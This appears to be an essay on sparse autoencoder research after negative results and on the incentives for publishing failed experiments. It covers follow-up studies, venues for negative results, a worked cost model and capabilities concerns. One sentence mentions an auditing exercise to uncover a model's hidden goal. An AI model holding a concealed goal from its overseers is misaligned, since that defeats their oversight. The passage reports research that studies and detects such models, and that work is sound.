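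The Google DeepMind team continued to make SAEs after the report. On 19 December 2025 it released *Gemma Scope 2*, a public collection of SAEs and transcoders, with more than a trillion parameters in total, for all sizes of the Gemma 3 models. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team says that fundamental research on SAEs is still a low priority but that it hopes other researchers will find the tools useful.

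Smaller findings in the March post, which mainly reported a failure, also helped the team build better SAEs for the collection. The researchers had recommended fine-tuning SAEs on chat data, and Gemma Scope 2 includes a fine-tuned version of every SAE for the chat models. They had also tried a penalty to stop latents from activating on too many tokens, and the new SAEs use a penalty with the same purpose.

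### What other researchers did next

Some researchers responded to the negative results by testing SAEs more strictly. In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues cited the DeepMind post and *AxBench* in asking whether SAEs find meaningful features at all. On a test of precise edits to a model's knowledge, their partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and fully trained ones 0.72. But one SAE design succeeded on their artificial data. When all 3,200 features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while a similar design, BatchTopK, closely matched only three. Those failures therefore cannot be a property of SAEs in general. Heap and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, also call for routine comparisons with random baselines.

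Researchers now use Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets to measure progress on SAEs. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) scores new SAEs on all 113 tasks. One of these SAEs averaged 76.5% accuracy with a single latent and 81.0% with five. Smith and colleagues had hoped their own experiment would serve a similar purpose, since even a task on which SAEs fail can be used to judge later versions.

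Other researchers have tried to rehabilitate SAEs. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) present a "partial rebuttal" of *AxBench*, arguing that its test relied on poor labels for the latents. They matched latents to the topic tags on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, kept the 50 best matches for each site, and tuned the steering strength for each latent. On several sites, steering with these latents came close to the *AxBench* score for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but still did worse than prompting the model.

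This is good evidence that the choice of latents matters, but the LoRA score is not directly comparable. It came from the original *AxBench* concepts, and the new topics may be easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that, on the part of the score that measures whether the topic appears, SAE steering improved even relative to prompting. Other results still show a large gap between SAEs and simpler methods. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, where a direction computed from raw activations scored 84.5 and an SAE version scored 42.3. They caution that the two methods used different layers, so the SAE itself may not explain the difference.

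A different defence accepts the negative results but limits their scope. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out that SAEs lost on tasks where the researcher already knew which concept to look for, and argue that they are still powerful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for, such as an unexpected source of bias in a model. The question-mark latent fits this description. The DeepMind team came to a similar view, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which proposes a way to improve SAEs, takes a similar view too. But SAEs used for discovery also need to be compared with strong baselines. Marks notes that ordinary semantic search did well in an exercise where researchers had to uncover a model's hidden goal, a task that had seemed to suit SAEs.

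Research on SAEs continued after the negative results. The 138 studies in Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey include 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026, up to mid-October. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that these figures are not a growth curve, partly because studies are dated by their latest published version, so a 2024 preprint can count towards 2025. Anthropic was still developing SAEs in June 2026, when it reported on turn-averaged ones.

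The DeepMind post had some influence on the team's own change of direction, which the team links to its SAE results, and helped motivate Korznikov and colleagues' tests. Its influence on the rest of the field is harder to isolate. *AxBench* appeared in January 2025 and Kantamneni and colleagues' paper in February, so doubts about SAEs were already spreading when the post came out in March. A researcher who moved away from SAEs that year could have been responding to any of the three, or to the new behaviour of more capable models.

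## The argument for publishing failures, and the incentives against it

A published failure may be worthwhile even if it only leads a few teams to spend their time on something else. This argument has four premises: other teams would otherwise try the same thing, a report would reach them, it would be reliable enough to act on, and it would save more effort than it took to write.

### Would other teams repeat the work?

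Karl and colleagues argue that machine learning now has so many researchers that, even in specialised subfields, they are bound to study the same problems and arrive at similar methods. They cite GoogLeNet and VGG, two successful image-recognition networks that separate groups developed independently at about the same time. Duplicated successes like these are easy to spot because both are published, but nobody knows how common duplicated failures are, since they mostly go unpublished.

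*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes a case in which two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made direct comparison impossible.

The same case shows that repeated work isn't always wasted. If the second team had read the first paper and moved on, the disagreement might have gone unnoticed. Google DeepMind's team also relied on repeated experiments when it deprioritised SAEs, because one failure would not have persuaded it. Publishing a failure therefore saves effort only when another attempt would have taught people little, which is more likely for a fifth attempt than for a second.

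### Would the report reach them?

Lan and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers share many small results and criticisms in blog posts, Twitter threads, Discord servers and private messages, where outsiders struggle to find them and they can disappear. Formal publication doesn't guarantee readers either. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a critique in the peer-reviewed journal Distill that has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

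In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Lee (2026) replies that language models have largely removed this obstacle. Lee argues that researchers used to leave failures unpublished because finding a relevant one took more effort than trying the idea again. A model that reads a hundred thousand words in seconds makes the search easy. But AI can also reduce the effort of trying the idea again, and Lee doesn't compare the two reductions.

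AI search is also biased against negative results. Chauhan (2026) notes in *Dead Science Walking* that a query phrased as a hypothesis tends to match the abstracts of papers that support it, and that authors often leave negative findings out of their titles and abstracts. A team can partly fix this by naming both the method and the failure in its paper's title.

### Could readers rely on it?

A method may fail because of poor tuning, faulty code or an unsuitable test. Karl and colleagues answer that successes have the same weakness, since a small improvement may depend on one lucky setting or on hand-picked datasets. Both do need careful experiments, but failure is harder to establish. A team can show that a method can work by finding one setting in which it does, whereas showing that it can't requires ruling out settings the team never tried. A modest claim, such as "this version failed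 on this task", is much easier to support, but it gives other teams less reason to abandon the method.

Critics make mistakes too. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a paper that disputed a proposed defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. The critics later found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims.

Lee suggests sorting failures into flawed experiments, sound experiments that found no effect, and cases where nobody can tell which of the two happened. Lee thinks sound experiments are almost always informative, but that a flawed one is worth reporting only if the mistake is common enough for a warning to help. Karl and colleagues want authors to share well-documented code and explain why the method failed, or at least offer an intuition. These steps make a report more reliable but also more work to write.

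### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Ten other teams each have a 30% chance of trying a method, and an attempt takes 8 weeks. On average three teams will try it, at a total cost of 24 weeks. A team that has already failed spends 2 weeks writing a report, and half of the teams that would have tried the method drop the idea after reading it. If the method is truly dead, the other teams save

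10 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 12 weeks,

which leaves a net gain of 10 weeks after the cost of writing.

Now suppose that the method would in fact have worked, and that each deterred team loses 50 weeks of net value. On average the report deters 1.5 teams, so the loss is 75 weeks. If p is the chance that the method would have worked, the expected gain in weeks is

12(1 − p) − 75p − 2 = 10 − 87p.

The report does net harm once p exceeds 10/87, or about 11.5%. By this reckoning, authors who are 85% sure that their method is a dead end should not persuade half of the interested teams to drop it. They could still describe what they tried and say which variations they think are worth testing. As Karl and colleagues point out, this gives a team that goes ahead anyway a much better starting point.

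The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With only two interested teams instead of ten, the report would save 2.4 weeks, barely more than the time needed to write it. The example may also exaggerate the harm, because it counts each deterred team's loss separately. If the field needs only one success, the harm depends on whether anyone still tries. The chance that nobody tries rises from about 3% (0.7¹⁰) to about 20% (0.85¹⁰), so the field would probably still make the discovery.

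It is hard to say how many interpretability researchers would drop a project after learning that a similar one had failed, but drug companies do respond to such news. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Krieger of drug development, where regulators require companies to report trial results. When a company saw a rival abandon a project, it became more likely to drop its own project if the two used similar technology.

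### Why teams keep failures to themselves

In the example, the authors spend the 2 weeks and gain none of the savings. They might gain reputation, but Karl and colleagues argue that reviewers treat beating the best existing method as an easily measured stand-in for a paper's worth. A researcher with a few months to spend is therefore more likely to get published by proposing a new method than by re-testing an old one. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, add that negative results attract few citations. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who discovered that a new training algorithm had beaten only a badly tuned baseline. The researcher posted this on Twitter but never wrote a paper, saying that the research community would not value one.

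Many failures never reach a reviewer because nobody writes them up. Chauhan cites a 2014 study of social science experiments in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published, and 60 points more likely to be written up. More sympathetic reviewers would help only if authors expected the sympathy and wrote up more of their failures.

Karl and colleagues think that failures of established methods are better regarded and more often published than failures of new ones. The SAE results fit this pattern, since many researchers already used SAEs. A new idea that fails in one lab has no such audience, but another team is especially likely to repeat the failure unknowingly because no published method exists to look up.

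Rivals can also benefit from a disclosed failure. In *Negative results in science*, Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2021) model researchers who compete to be first with a risky project and may each privately learn that it is bad. As Karl and colleagues summarise it, both society and the competing researchers prefer to publish negative results in contests that, unlike a race for the first patent, are not winner-takes-all.

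The 2025 version of the model shows why sharing bad news achieves so little in a winner-takes-all race. Suppose that n firms share all their bad news and have seen none so far. They invest at the time t when

p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀)e^(−λnt)) = I.

Here p₀ is the initial chance that the project is good, λ is the rate at which each firm would discover a bad one, and I is the cost of investing as a fraction of the prize. The left side is the firms' growing confidence that the project is good. With invented values of p₀ = 0.5, I = 0.8 and λ = 0.1 per month, two firms would invest after about 7 months and four after about 3.5. More shared information makes the firms confident sooner, but because they are racing, they invest as soon as their expected profit reaches zero and so gain nothing from the extra information.

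A firm gains an advantage if it is known to disclose less than its rival. For this reason, Bobtcheff and colleagues warn that rules promoting disclosure can backfire when competition is severe, and *Negative results in science* recommends reducing winner-takes-all rewards before regulating transparency. Competition in interpretability is probably less extreme than in the patent race, since several groups have earned recognition for similar work on SAEs. But a team that shares its dead ends still gives its rivals an advantage if they hide theirs.

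### How much goes missing

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve fluid-related equations. Of 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline for the comparison. McGreivy and Hakim also found evidence that researchers often leave out unfavourable outcomes or don't publish failed projects. Weak baselines also hide failures, because they make negative results look positive. In interpretability, Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found that much of an apparent SAE advantage disappeared when the comparison used a better probe.

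*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 standard psychology papers with 71 Registered Reports, for which a journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. The paper's first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Scheel and colleagues describe a reduction in publication bias or false positives as a plausible factor in this gap. Publication bias may not explain all of it, because researchers choose the format and may prefer Registered Reports for hypotheses they doubt.

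Neither study measures publication bias in interpretability research. They make it likely that the field has some, since its researchers face similar pressures, but they can't show how much. Measuring it would require a list of the projects that interpretability teams started, including those that never led to a paper or post.

### Workshops, tracks and platforms

One remedy is to give failures their own venue. I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB) is a series of workshops on negative results at major machine learning conferences. The ICLR workshop in April 2026 was about where large language models need to improve, and the NeurIPS workshop, due to take place on 11 December 2026, is about failures of AI in biology. Neither focuses on interpretability. Karl and colleagues argue that subfields need their own venues, because one workshop a year for all of machine learning gives researchers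 too little chance of publishing an important failure. But such venues can fade, and a journal for negative results in machine learning and language processing has seen little activity in recent years.

Schaeffer and colleagues propose a "Refutations and Critiques" track at the main conferences for peer-reviewed critiques, each linked to the original paper. Reviewers would judge a submission partly by the influence of the work it criticised. This would suit a challenge to SAEs, or to a well-known claim about them. It would do little for a team whose own new idea failed, because the team would have no influential paper to refute.

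Lan and colleagues propose a platform specifically for interpretability research, where researchers can post replications, partial results and failures at any time, and others can comment on them or continue the work. User profiles would record these contributions, which might eventually count in hiring. The platform could make scattered failures easier to find, but it does not exist yet, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet gathered the active users it needs. The incentive to contribute would also depend on whether employers care about the profiles.

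Karl and colleagues suggest a change to peer review that resembles Registered Reports. Authors would first submit their idea and experimental design without results, so reviewers could not reject a paper at that stage because its method did not outperform others. But planning studies in public has not caught on in machine learning. Karl and colleagues attribute this partly to how fast the field moves.

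Conferences could also release the papers they reject, some of which presumably report failures. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan et al., 2025) surveyed 2,385 people involved in peer review and found that only 27.1% supported releasing all rejected manuscripts. Respondents' main worry was that later reviewers would hold an earlier rejection against a resubmitted paper.

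Informal posts, like those from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the quickest way to publish a failure. If the authors in the worked example spent one working day on a post instead of 2 weeks on a report, they would spend 90% less time. The post would do net harm if its chance of being wrong exceeded about 13.6%, only slightly above the report's threshold of 11.5%. A short post therefore makes it much easier for authors to share a failure, but they should be almost as cautious about telling others to stop.

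### AI tools that repeat old failures

Chauhan argues that unpublished failures will matter more as AI systems start to generate and test hypotheses. A system that learns from a literature full of successes may propose an idea that researchers have already disproved, which Chauhan calls "confident rediscovery". Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the theory that exerting self-control uses up a limited supply of it. A large replication across many laboratories found little support for this, but a system that retrieved only the earlier papers could still design new treatments around the theory. An AI agent that had read only the SAE papers of 2023 and 2024 might make a similar mistake in interpretability.

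Chauhan measures the distortion as the share of published hypotheses that appear successful minus the share that hold up. For psychology, this is roughly 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Chauhan estimates that searching, writing and automated review could multiply the bias by 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 respectively, or 2.18 in total. These multipliers are assumptions based on related research, and the estimates of the distortion come from psychology and biomedicine, so the figures are weak evidence of how often an AI system would repeat a failed interpretability experiment.

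There is some evidence that records of failure help. Lee cites a 2025 chemistry study in which a language model predicted reactions more accurately after its training data included failed ones. Lee has not tested the wider argument, though, and warns that a large number of low-effort reports could be worse than the current lack of failure reports. Automated research also changes the worked example. If AI agents make more attempts, there are more repeats to prevent, but if each attempt takes hours instead of weeks, preventing a repeat saves less time.

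### Could published failures speed up AI capabilities?

Some AI safety researchers object more generally to publishing interpretability work, on the grounds that people who understand how a model works can use that knowledge to build a more powerful one. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives the example of close study of attention, which led to many fundamental improvements in models, though the paper counts this in the field's favour. Supporters of publication reply that interpretability has contributed little to capabilities so far, and that secrecy would slow a small field that needs more people.

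The objection is weaker for failures. A company learns almost nothing about building a stronger model from reading that SAEs lost to linear probes. But a report that saves safety researchers time can also save time for anyone hoping to use the same method to improve a model's performance. A good diagnosis of why a method failed, like the discovery that training signals fade in recurrent networks, can help them even more.

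That discovery was about how to train models, however, and most failed interpretability methods have less to do with training. The risk is greatest when authors explain a failure in a way that suggests a better design or training method, and Karl and colleagues think a deep explanation is one of the things that make a negative result worth publishing. In those cases the authors could first show the work to a few people they trust, as some of the worried researchers recommend for any risky finding. A report that a probe or an SAE did worse than its baseline would rarely need this precaution.
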